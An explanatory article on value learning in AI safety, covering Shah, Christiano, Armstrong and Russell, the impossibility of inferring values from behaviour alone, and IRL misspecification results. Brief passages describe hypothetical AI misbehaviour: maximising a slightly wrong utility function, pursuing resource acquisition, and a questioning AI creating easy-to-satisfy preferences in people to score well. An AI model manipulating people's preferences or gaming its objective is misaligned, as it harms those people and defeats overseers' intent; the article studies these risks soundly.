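# Ambitious and narrow value learning: Shah, Christiano, Armstrong and Russell on teaching AI what people want

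## What ambitious and narrow value learning mean

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people want, mostly from how they behave, so that nobody has to write it all down in advance. Researchers use the term for two different projects. Ambitious value learning means learning from human behaviour an explicit rule for ranking outcomes that is good enough for a far more capable AI to maximise safely. Narrow value learning means learning to do what people want in a limited domain, or learning their more immediate goals.

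Much of the debate appears in *Value Learning*, a series of posts that Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, put together on the Alignment Forum in 2018 and 2019. The first part is about whether the ambitious project can work, the second is about whether a powerful AI needs a utility function, and the third is about narrow value learning. Shah wrote most of the posts and took the rest from others, including Paul Christiano and Stuart Armstrong. Christiano came to alignment from a doctorate in learning theory and ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published his own plan in 2019 for building a utility function out of a person's preferences. The same year, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded Shah's centre, proposed that machines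 should stay uncertain about what people want.

Suppose a woman cycles to work on dry days and pays for the bus when it rains. Her *policy* is the full description of what she would do in every situation, including ones that never come up, such as a bus strike or snow in May. A *reward function* scores states and actions. Hers might add points for arriving dry and subtract points for the fare and for each minute lost. A *utility function* gives a number to a whole outcome or history, such as a year of commuting, with higher numbers for better years. The two functions play the same role in the arguments here. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the scores from behaviour. An observer who sees her pay only on wet days might infer that arriving dry is worth more to her than the fare. That inference assumes that she is choosing well and not just following a habit, and a good deal of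 the case against ambitious value learning depends on assumptions of this kind.

### The ambitious version

Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, treats ambitious value learning as an answer to the specification problem, which is the problem of *defining* the behaviour we would want from an AI system. Computing that behaviour is a separate problem, so a scheme can be completely impractical as long as its definition would in theory determine what the AI should do. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, which would even allow us to put a person into an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with fake memories of their life so far, and watch what they do.

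In this approach, the AI maximises the expected value of a utility function that it represents explicitly. Programmers are unlikely to write a good one by hand, since even small errors in a stated objective can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space when given suitable data, so the idea is to learn the function from human behaviour.

Ambitious value learning aims to exceed human performance, so that a machine can make the world better for people than they could make it themselves. For that, the machine needs the standard by which people would judge an improvement. Much work on IRL aims instead to copy people, which can at best match their performance. A machine that copied the cyclist's policy would cycle and take the bus as she does, whereas one that had learned her scores could find a better route that she never thought of.

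Even complete success would leave some safety problems unsolved. With finite data, a system might act on its utility function before the learning had converged, meet new situations where the learned function no longer held, or get stuck on a mediocre answer during training. Shah deliberately assumes these problems away, because if the project fails even with infinite data and computing power, better engineering will not fix it. Shah calls the project "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming for."

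Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular commenter on these posts, noticed a problem with the generous assumptions. Someone given different life experiences may become a different person with different values, so it is unclear whose utility function the simulations would reveal. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories, and adding fake experiences only from that point on. This helps with differences in past experience, but less with future ones, since the order in which someone hears two good moral arguments might change what they end up caring about. Shah conceded that anyone who takes such differences to mean different values has a good reason to think the search for one true human utility function is doomed, along with every other scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility.

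People contradict themselves, so it isn't obvious that a "true" utility function exists. Shah replies that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Another commenter found this no clearer than the phrase "true utility function", because "best" is still a value judgement and nobody has said how to check it. Shah also thinks that a function close to the right one might still lead to a great future.

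### Two definitions of the narrow version

Christiano had drawn the distinction earlier, in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (October 2015), where he described the two as ends of a spectrum. Ambitious value learning means the AI learns someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If that person died tomorrow, the AI could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want. Over months and years it might pursue quite different subgoals from those people would choose. Narrow value learning means the AI learns the subgoals and instrumental values (things wanted for the sake of something else) that a person already has, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors the person would recognise as errors, but otherwise it follows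 their plan.

Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, instead defines narrow value learning by its results, as learning that produces behaviour we want in some narrow domain, with no expectation that the behaviour will carry over to novel circumstances. This definition does not require the machine to represent preferences. It also does not limit the machine to human-level performance, because a supervisor can often judge a performance that she could not give herself, and a machine that learns from her judgements can surpass her.

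Shah thinks the two definitions describe the same thing, but they differ on imitation learning, where a system reproduces what its supervisor does. Shah considers this the simplest form of narrow value learning. As a commenter pointed out, it doesn't seem to qualify under Christiano's definition, because the system learns actions and no goals. Shah answered that a *sufficiently good* imitator would have to learn instrumental goals to work well in its domain. That is plausible for capable systems, which matter most, but not for crude ones, so the definitions disagree only about the crude ones.

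Copying actions and inferring goals can also lead to different behaviour, as another comment under the post illustrates. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y the other half, and the machine can predict the details of X but not of Y. A pure copier does X half the time and botches Y the other half. An IRL system can learn that X earns a decent reward, since otherwise the person would not do it, so it can do X every time.

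The other awkward case is a narrow learner whose domain is everything. Shah ranks narrow learners by how general their domain is, from a system that learns what food someone likes up to one that works out their life goals and helps them succeed. He accepts that the most general narrow learner, whose domain is all possible inputs, amounts to ambitious value learning plus some practical method of getting the defined behaviour. Christiano draws the line by how far the machine departs from the person's own plans, rather than by breadth. His assistant could help with every subgoal a person has, in every part of life, and remain narrow so long as it never replaced those subgoals with its own idea of what would serve the person's deeper values.

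### Why the ambitious project looked unavoidable

If the ambitious version is so hard, one might wonder why anyone set out to do it. Shah reconstructs the reasoning as four premises:

1. People cannot exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are. If they could find a way, the agent could find it too, and patch it.
2. Anything that nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility, that is, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
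3. Maximising even a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe. (This is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what we want tends to stop tracking it once something optimises hard for the measure.)
4. Human values are complex and fragile, so the right utility function is hard to get.

Together these suggest that the utility function is the only part of a superintelligent AI that people could still influence, because mathematics determines the rest. Alignment then has to consist of getting the utility function right.

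The link between exploitation and utility rests on coherence arguments. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and keep trading until it has no money left. Consistent preferences prevent this. The best-known result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

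Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent would look like an expected utility maximiser and denies that this tells us anything. Take any policy whatever, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects 1 at every step and any other policy collects less, so the policy maximises utility perfectly. (If a deviation could make the history run longer, the utility has to drop to 0 permanently after the first wrong action, or deviating might collect more in total.) The construction works even for a robot that twitches at random, which has no goals in any ordinary sense and which nobody can exploit, because it isn't trying to keep anything. And if every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, learning that an AI maximises one doesn't rule out any behaviour. The premise about catastrophe weakens too, because the danger comes from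 slightly wrong *goals*, and a utility function that wrongly gives a 1 to some history in which a person stubs a toe is slightly wrong but quite harmless.

Shah gives the example of a pocket calculator, which one can describe as an agent with the goal of giving correct answers. This description works until someone hits the calculator with a hammer and asks for 5 + 3. Someone relying on it would then predict 8, while anyone who knows how calculators work would expect no answer. Describing the calculator as a maximiser of a simple utility function is therefore useful only within a limited range of circumstances and actions.

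None of this shows that AI is safe. Shah agrees that the classic worries apply to an AI whose internal reasoning maximises some simple utility function. Shah also thinks people will likely build goal-directed systems, which could have the usual subgoals, such as acquiring resources. Shah later came to see this as more likely, because deep reinforcement learning seemed to have a better chance of producing powerful AI than it had when the sequence was written. But the argument does affect which remedies are available. Supplying the right goal would be the only option if mathematics forced every superintelligence to have goals, whereas if AI has goals because people build it that way, they could try to build something else that does the same work.

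Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, defends the coherence arguments in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She objects that Shah's case is all about logical implication, while what matters is probability. Coherence may leave every behaviour possible and still make some behaviours much more likely. Grace also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its actions. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then takes a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays more than it first offered, for less. An observer can say that the program wanted exactly this sequence, but it may in fact be built to favour both memberships and money, and weigh them inconsistently from one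 choice to the next. In that case its makers have reason to change it, and so does the program itself if it can. Grace guesses that such repairs mostly produce a less wasteful version of the same agent, which is therefore more effectively goal-directed, and very seldom a twitching robot. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, since humans are still incoherent.

In the comments, Grace and Shah agreed on most of this. Grace distinguished having goals weakly (some drive towards something, at least sometimes) from having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively), and Shah accepted that coherence arguments help explain how an agent gets from weak goals to strong ones. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly, and in 2021 found it questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Shah approved of a summary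 page that Grace then wrote, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Part of the disagreement had been over the word "imply", which Shah's post used in the logical sense and many readers took in the everyday, probabilistic sense. After a suggestion in the same thread, the post's title now uses "entail" instead.

Grace's reply needs preferences that exist inside an agent, separately from its behaviour, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody can yet say what those are. He compared utility to health points in a computer game, which are well defined within the game and have some relation to real health, but would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. This seems right as a criticism of the theory, but it doesn't refute Grace's practical point. Companies now train AI systems by reinforcement learning on whether a task came out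 well, so it is easier than it was in 2021 to accept that capable systems will have goals, at least weakly. But this reason depends on how people build AI, and Shah always allowed for reasons of that kind. The ambitious project may still be worth attempting, but the coherence theorems do not show that it is necessary.

### How far narrow learning might reach

Giving up on ambitious value learning only helps if something narrower can do the job, and Christiano saw why it might not. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, using means no human would think of, and people will eventually want to use that ability. An assistant that only corrects recognisable mistakes seems to waste it. Christiano gives three reasons to think narrow value learning can do more than this suggests.

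One is that some instrumental goals are very large. People want to remain in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, to acquire resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. A machine that had learned these goals robustly could use all its abilities to pursue them. Its users would not fall far behind competitors, and they would keep control of whatever it gained. It would need a sound concept of "meaningful control", but it would not have to settle questions on which human intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking its users as circumstances changed.

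Christiano's next reason is that a machine might help someone think about what she wants for the distant future even if it cannot infer this itself. It could do so by removing errors that run against her immediate aims as she reasons. She could also have plenty of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools. Her conclusions could then define value, so that an outcome is good to the extent that she would judge it good after long deliberation of this kind. If this works, narrow learning would help achieve something close to the ambitious goal, with the person rather than the machine working out what she values.

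Another possibility is bootstrapping, where people use AI assistants to form and carry out very sophisticated plans. Help with short-term goals could then be all they need. Christiano offers these ideas as sketches, and says that the relation between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems is not well understood.

Wei Dai questioned the weakest point, the treatment of large instrumental goals. In a discussion under one of the later posts, Shah had speculated that a narrow learner unsure about someone's long-term instrumental goals might choose to keep that person's options open. Dai asked why a system that can do that wouldn't try to learn the person's final goals instead. Shah replied that there are philosophical difficulties in learning all of those exactly, while people do know some of their long-term instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources.

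But Dai pointed out that "acquiring resources" can mean two things to a learner. It might learn how much a gram of each useful material is worth under conditions it has already seen, which is fairly easy but will not generalise well. Or it might learn the general concept of a resource, and work out what counts as one in an unfamiliar environment and how much of one to trade for another. That would be very useful, but Dai could not see how a machine would do it without at least a rough idea of what the resources were ultimately for. Humans can do it for each other because they have a fairly good idea of each other's final values.

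Shah had the general concept in mind, but conceded that the AI would have learned some idea of final values: that people don't want to die, that they probably want happiness rather than suffering, and that they would like conscious life to continue. It could not turn these into a function to maximise. Dai compared this to a human assistant who knows roughly what the boss cares about in life and uses that knowledge to do the job better, without trying to maximise the boss's deepest values directly. On this reading, narrow value learning is a way of building corrigibility into an algorithm, meaning a disposition to try to do what people want and to accept their correction. Shah liked that description better than any other so far, though it still felt slightly wrong to him.

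A narrow learner that only schedules appointments doesn't need any idea of its user's final values, but one that gathers resources for her or keeps her options open needs a rough idea of them. That idea can be vaguer than an ambitious learner's, and most of the narrow learner's advantage comes from being able to go back and ask her. If it gets the idea by watching what she does, it too needs some assumption about how her behaviour relates to what she wants.

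## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a person's values

A learner needs assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, even when data are plentiful. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, written out as a lookup table. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy problem because it has no practical difficulties, but he thinks it is still wide open.

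The table already predicts everything the person will do, but a perfectly accurate model of her behaviour only lets a machine imitate her. This differs from most of machine learning, where a more accurate model is a better one. To do better than she does, the machine has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Any gain over human performance therefore comes from the *mistake model*, the assumption about how people's behaviour departs from what they want. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing a mistake model, because two of them can fit the table equally well and disagree about which behaviour is mistaken.

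In a narrow domain, a crude model of human error is good enough. Someone driving from A to B is roughly rational, and an observer can treat her lapses as random noise. Christiano doubts that this works for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a messy set of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most likely principled answer to what a brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants as the answer. He suspects that progress in cognitive science would mostly show that the question was badly defined.

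### One choice, four explanations

Perhaps a machine could learn the mistakes and the values together, from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process, with all its biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. If π is the person's policy, a pair fits when

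p(R) = π.

The observer knows π exactly and has to work out both p and R, which is one equation with two unknowns.

Take a woman who always chooses cake over salad. At least four pairs fit.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What an AI maximising the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
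| Indifferent, acts by habit | Picks cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Weak-willed salad-lover | Adds 2 to cake because it is tempting, then picks the higher total | 0 | 1 | Salad |

Watching her for longer doesn't settle the question, because the other explanations can fit the new behaviour too. If she keeps no cake in the house and complains about her diet, weak will starts to look like the best explanation, but perhaps she loves cake and also likes empty cupboards and complaining. The same problem came up when Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed Shah. Filan objected that people who eat cake also wear seat belts, so they plainly care about staying alive. Shah answered that a learner which assumes perfect rationality would instead conclude that people dislike violent accidents and don't mind dying of whatever cake causes. One can keep adding distinctions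 like this to the reward function until everything she does looks deliberate.

Even knowing an agent's full program may not reveal its values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an observer flips a switch, then presses a different button until the observer flips it back. Flipping the switch could be coercive brain surgery, a release from annoying social obligations, or a change in which button gives the agent pleasure. All three interpretations fit the program. People have similar switches, since drugs, propaganda and other manipulation can change what they do.

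### What the theorems prove

For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π, since a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. Observing behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that no *ought* follows from an *is*. The problem is worse than the ambiguities that IRL researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and observing a rational agent in enough different environments resolves most of the other known ambiguities, but observing an irrational agent in more environments may not resolve anything.

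The possible harm is large. The *regret* of an AI's policy is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the worst regret is 2, which results from serving cake to someone for whom cake is worth −1 and salad 1. An AI that chooses by tossing a coin keeps its worst-case expected regret as low as possible, but it still loses 1 on average if she has the strongest possible preference either way. Her behaviour can't rule out such a preference, because every reward function fits it.

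Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem, although it usually solves problems like it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing. Applying p to R gives π, so any pair that fits contains a program for π and can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. But a few extra lines of code turn that shortest program into any of three *degenerate* pairs, shown in the first three rows of the table: a reward-maximising planner with a reward of 1 for whatever she does, the same pair with both signs flipped, and a planner that ignores its reward. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible.

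Every pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that treats each reward as its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. The signs add almost nothing to the length of the description, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite. For the weak-willed salad-lover, the negated reward is 0 for cake and −1 for salad, and an AI maximising it would serve cake.

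These proofs need a "reasonable" programming language, one in which steps like flipping a sign or picking the largest number take only short programs. One could design a language that encodes the right answer as a single 0, but the designer would have to know the right answer first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either, though Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this.

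The claim that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported by argument. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, change what people will pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the planner has to include the size of that difference. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. Any account therefore involves many choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. People have also looked for a simple procedure for a very long time without finding one. A proof is out of reach for now because "sensible" is hard to define formally, and a good definition would nearly solve the problem.

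If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity leads away from the right answer. Even if it is false, that preference would not distinguish the right answer from its twin or the degenerate pairs.

Introducing Armstrong's post in the *Value Learning* sequence, Shah noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Engineers use *regularisation*, which covers many ways of penalising complicated models during training, and the proof does not clearly extend to all of them. Shah thought it suggested that the others would fail too. Anyone who hopes otherwise needs a reason why their chosen penalty would favour sensible pairs when simplicity in general does not.

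### Would a few natural assumptions be enough?

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought he had made too much of the result. In the commenter's view, it shows that a learner needs assumptions, and many natural ones are available. The commenter gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves instead. The anti-rational reading implies that they wanted to be stabbed, which seems reason enough to discard it after a single observation.

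Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding enough information to exclude them all more or less amounts to writing the right one by hand. Nobody had spelled out the natural assumptions in enough detail to make IRL work, and Armstrong wanted to see them written down before having any confidence in them. The commenter then proposed scoring the pair on whether it predicts what people do, whether the reward function by itself rates what they do above what they decline to do, and whether both parts are simple.

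In the cake example, the proposed rule picks the rational cake-lover because it selects the explanation in which the reward function alone favours whatever she does. That is a good guess about most people, but it is wrong about a weak-willed salad-lover. A narrow learner could tolerate such errors more easily than an ambitious one, which is supposed to improve on people's systematic mistakes. The knife example also works only because we already assume that people don't want to stab themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for such beliefs about what counts as a preference or as rational, which observation alone cannot supply. People must share many of these assumptions, or they could not read each other's intentions as well as they do. So the commenter was right that the theorem does not prove that IRL must fail, and Armstrong agreed that he wanted to make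 it work.

### When the mistake model is wrong

A learner's assumptions can be false, which researchers call *misspecification*. Steinhardt and Evans describe in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) how an observer can be wrong about what a person can do, what she knows, or what her long-term plans are. If she walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. An observer who ignores forgetting may infer that someone who keeps resetting a password enjoys doing it.

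Their main example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. One IRL model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After she spends six days relaxing, it gives a very high probability that she doesn't care enough about the paper to do the work. When she finally writes it, that probability drops back to roughly where it began, because the model now treats her whole week as noise. Another model allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to rewards close in time, and it never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

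Collecting more data may not reveal that a model of someone's values is wrong. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions. A model that includes her goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors would bring it below 99%, and training for accuracy would then select the model that is wrong about her values.

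Biased behaviour can reveal a person's values if the observer knows about the bias, but knowing about it is difficult. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole between a person and two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows about her optimism learns more from her than from the rational person.

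### Learning the mistakes from data

If researchers can't write down the right model of people's mistakes, they might train a neural network to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of simulated person: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two hyperbolic discounters, only one of which foresaw its own temptations. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

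The learner received 8,000 demonstrations and assumed that a person plans in the same way in every maze. This assumption alone does not avoid the impossibility result, so the researchers tried two additions. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 mazes, and it learned the planner from those before inferring the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, they gave it no rewards, but it started with a planner trained on simulated optimal behaviour and adjusted the planner and rewards together. They scored each version by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect when planning with the inferred rewards.

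Assuming optimal behaviour scored 67.0% on average, and assuming noisy rationality scored 79.7%. Learning the planner scored 89.5% with some rewards known and 86.4% with the near-optimal start. Joint learning without that start scored 2.6%, about as well as a random reward function, but it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. This illustrates Christiano's point that a model can predict behaviour more accurately while having learned almost nothing about values.

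The neural planner was also only approximate. An exact planning algorithm scored 98.1% on the optimal person, while the learner that knew some rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the gain from learning the biases. Their full results are more mixed, because exact planning does best where its assumptions roughly fit the person and can do very badly elsewhere. The exact planner scored above 96% on four of the five noise-free biased people, but only 8.7% on the person who was noisy and otherwise unbiased. Its average over all twelve people was 71.9%, below both learners.

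These were easy conditions, in which finding the best square in the maze was most of the task. Real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would make the assumption of a single planner false. Shah later told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work.

### How much error IRL can tolerate

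A mistake model will never be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one gives nearly right values. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates none. The standard model that tolerates the most is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. A learner using it still identifies the best policies if the person follows some other rule, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To rank *all* policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about how noisy her choices are.

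None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) or in how actions change the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that they had been too optimistic in 2023, when they presumed that a small error of this kind would do little damage. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

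The reason is a kind of change to the rewards that behaviour can't reveal. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and when the person moves from s to s′ add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount rate. She gains Φ on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so her ranking of policies stays the same. If the learner uses a slightly different rate γ′, the payments no longer cancel, and a leftover reward of (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) remains for reaching s′. The difference between the rates may be tiny, but Φ can be as large as one likes, so the leftover can swamp everything else. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so this is a realistic error to make.

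Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward function that is almost the reverse of the true one. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the counterexamples are people with only a slight preference, who act nearly at random whichever way it goes. A tiny error in recording their choices can reverse the inferred preference, but they don't lose much as a result.

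These are all worst-case results over every possible reward function, so they show that guarantees are missing, not that IRL usually goes badly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) examines whether it helps to know something about the true reward function beforehand. Sometimes it does. For instance, knowing that only one transition in the environment carries a reward leaves no freedom in choosing Φ. But someone has to know that this is true of the person. Rescaling all rewards to a standard size does not remove the sensitivity to small errors in the policy.

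Recent work still relies on assumptions about behaviour, and mostly looks for ones that are more realistic or sufficient to identify the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, within an assumed model of behaviour, already knowing a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state would determine the reward function exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if people don't follow the assumed model, the method still returns a definite reward function, which need not be theirs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for people who are still learning, whereas earlier work on suboptimal behaviour assumed a fixed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) concerns people whose foresight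 depends on their situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity to an agent's beliefs about the world, which affect what it will do in new circumstances.

### Ways out

Shah collected the remaining options in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), without judging how feasible they were. The simplest is to accept some misspecification and hope that the resulting utility function is good enough. The AI could also optimise less hard. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one, so an error in the utility function does less damage.

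Another option is to build in assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, for example that regret is bad, or that what people say they want should mostly agree with what they do. The woman who eats cake and says she wishes she had chosen the salad would then count as weak-willed. The AI would need a rule for cases where speech and action conflict. Shah knew of no work that provided one, but was optimistic about the approach.

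Being uncertain about the utility function does not solve the problem by itself. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* argues that once an AI has all the evidence it could ever have, it will maximise the average of the utility functions that remain, which is itself a single utility function. Suppose the AI gives equal probability to the four explanations of why the woman chooses cake. Cake then has an average reward of 0 and salad 0.25, so the AI serves her salad, though she has never chosen it, and none of her later choices between the two will change that. Shah adds that most researchers don't offer uncertainty as a solution to this problem, and that it can be useful for other reasons.

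The last option is to look at the planner's internal structure, since two people who behave identically may still reach their decisions differently. Armstrong took this approach in his own plan.

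## Armstrong's plan to build a utility function from a person's preferences

Armstrong published his plan in June 2019 as *Research Agenda v0.9* and explained it that September in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*. Because behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants, he looks for preferences in the mental models people use to imagine how things might go. If a woman eats cake while picturing salad as the better choice, Armstrong counts her as preferring salad.

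Treating these judgements as preferences is a normative assumption, as Armstrong admits. We choose to make it, and no fact about the world forces us to. Once we do, the impossibility result no longer applies, because mental models are not part of behaviour. Armstrong argues that actions can be lapses and statements can be lies, but someone who knows she is lying is saying something different from what she models internally. That argument is persuasive for deliberate lies but less so for gut reactions, which Armstrong also wants to include. Many people fear flying and wish they didn't, and both attitudes are internal. The plan has to resolve such conflicts later, using people's preferences about their own preferences.

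### Collecting the pieces

The basic unit is the *partial preference*, a comparison, made inside a mental model, of situations that differ in one respect. Someone going to the cinema might imagine the evening with and without a friend. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend, and leaves out almost everything else in the universe. In an earlier post, *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong writes the comparison as a function J. If A is the evening with the friend and B the evening alone, then

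J(A, B) = w and J(B, A) = −w.

The sign shows which situation she prefers, and the size of w is the preference's *weight*, meaning how strongly she feels about it. Armstrong concedes that weight is hard to define. J has no value for situations she has never compared.

A commenter objected that a person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow, which seems to break the rule about signs. Armstrong treats this as a preference that depends on circumstances. The commenter accepted that but remained uneasy for two reasons. Overlooking this condition was so easy that it suggested there were others, and "preference" might only be our label for a pattern in what people do.

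An AI also has to know what the parts of a person's mental model refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes to solve it by testing whether a proposed meaning makes good predictions. If researchers think a pattern of neural firing means "rabbit", they can check whether it predicts that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. If they think a pattern means "hunger" but it appears only during sex, that meaning is wrong. The method is open to a kind of overfitting, since someone could pick an internal variable so contrived that it matches almost anything in the outside world. It also can't separate concepts that always occur together, but Armstrong thinks this matters little within ordinary experience.

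At any moment a person is using very few of her mental models, so the AI needs a way to learn about the others. Armstrong proposes the *one-step hypothetical*, a short question or event that would make her think of a situation and judge it. For example, it might make her consider whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. She doesn't have to answer aloud, and in most cases nobody would ask her. Instead, the AI estimates what she would think if this were the first such question in, say, a week.

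The questions are short because long ones can change people. An AI that asks enough questions can create the preferences it reports, and if it will later be scored on satisfying them, it has a reason to create ones that are easy to satisfy. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Armstrong estimates that a real questioner could ask someone one or two things about a violin before her attitude to it changed and tainted the later answers. A reader, tailcalled, asked whether the *first* answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually think more about a subject as they go on. Armstrong's definition favours the woman's initial reaction over her judgement after she has thought about it, which is a substantive choice. When asked whether the hypotheticals reveal preferences or force people to invent them, he answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict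 each other more than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random.

### Putting them together

The AI next groups similar partial preferences and generalises them. Liking one film with one friend becomes part of a broader liking for films and for company, and a fear of one dark alley becomes a fear of violence and theft anywhere. Some concepts, such as "natural", lose much of their meaning in unfamiliar settings. People who want "natural" products usually associate the word with health, tradition and low pollution, so Armstrong would apply those associations in such settings. He also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations. Where a preference depends on a false belief, the AI keeps the underlying preference. If a man wants to date someone because he expects it to make him happy and respected, the AI records his desire for happiness and respect, and steers him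 away from the relationship if it wouldn't bring them.

The generalised preferences then need a common scale. Armstrong currently gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome 0. He looked for a method with all the desirable formal properties but didn't find one. The AI multiplies each scaled preference by its weight and adds the results. Armstrong expects addition to handle most contradictions, since two preferences are seldom exactly opposed. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies can do charity work and play aggressive online games.

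*Identity preferences* concern what sort of person someone is. An example is wanting to understand black holes oneself, as opposed to wanting somebody to understand them. Armstrong thinks such preferences are more fragile than others and suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum, which stays close to the score of the least satisfied preference, instead of adding them. Addition treats satisfying one preference completely and another not at all as equal to half-satisfying both. A smoothed minimum favours half-satisfying both, so no part of a person's identity is lost in exchange for gains elsewhere.

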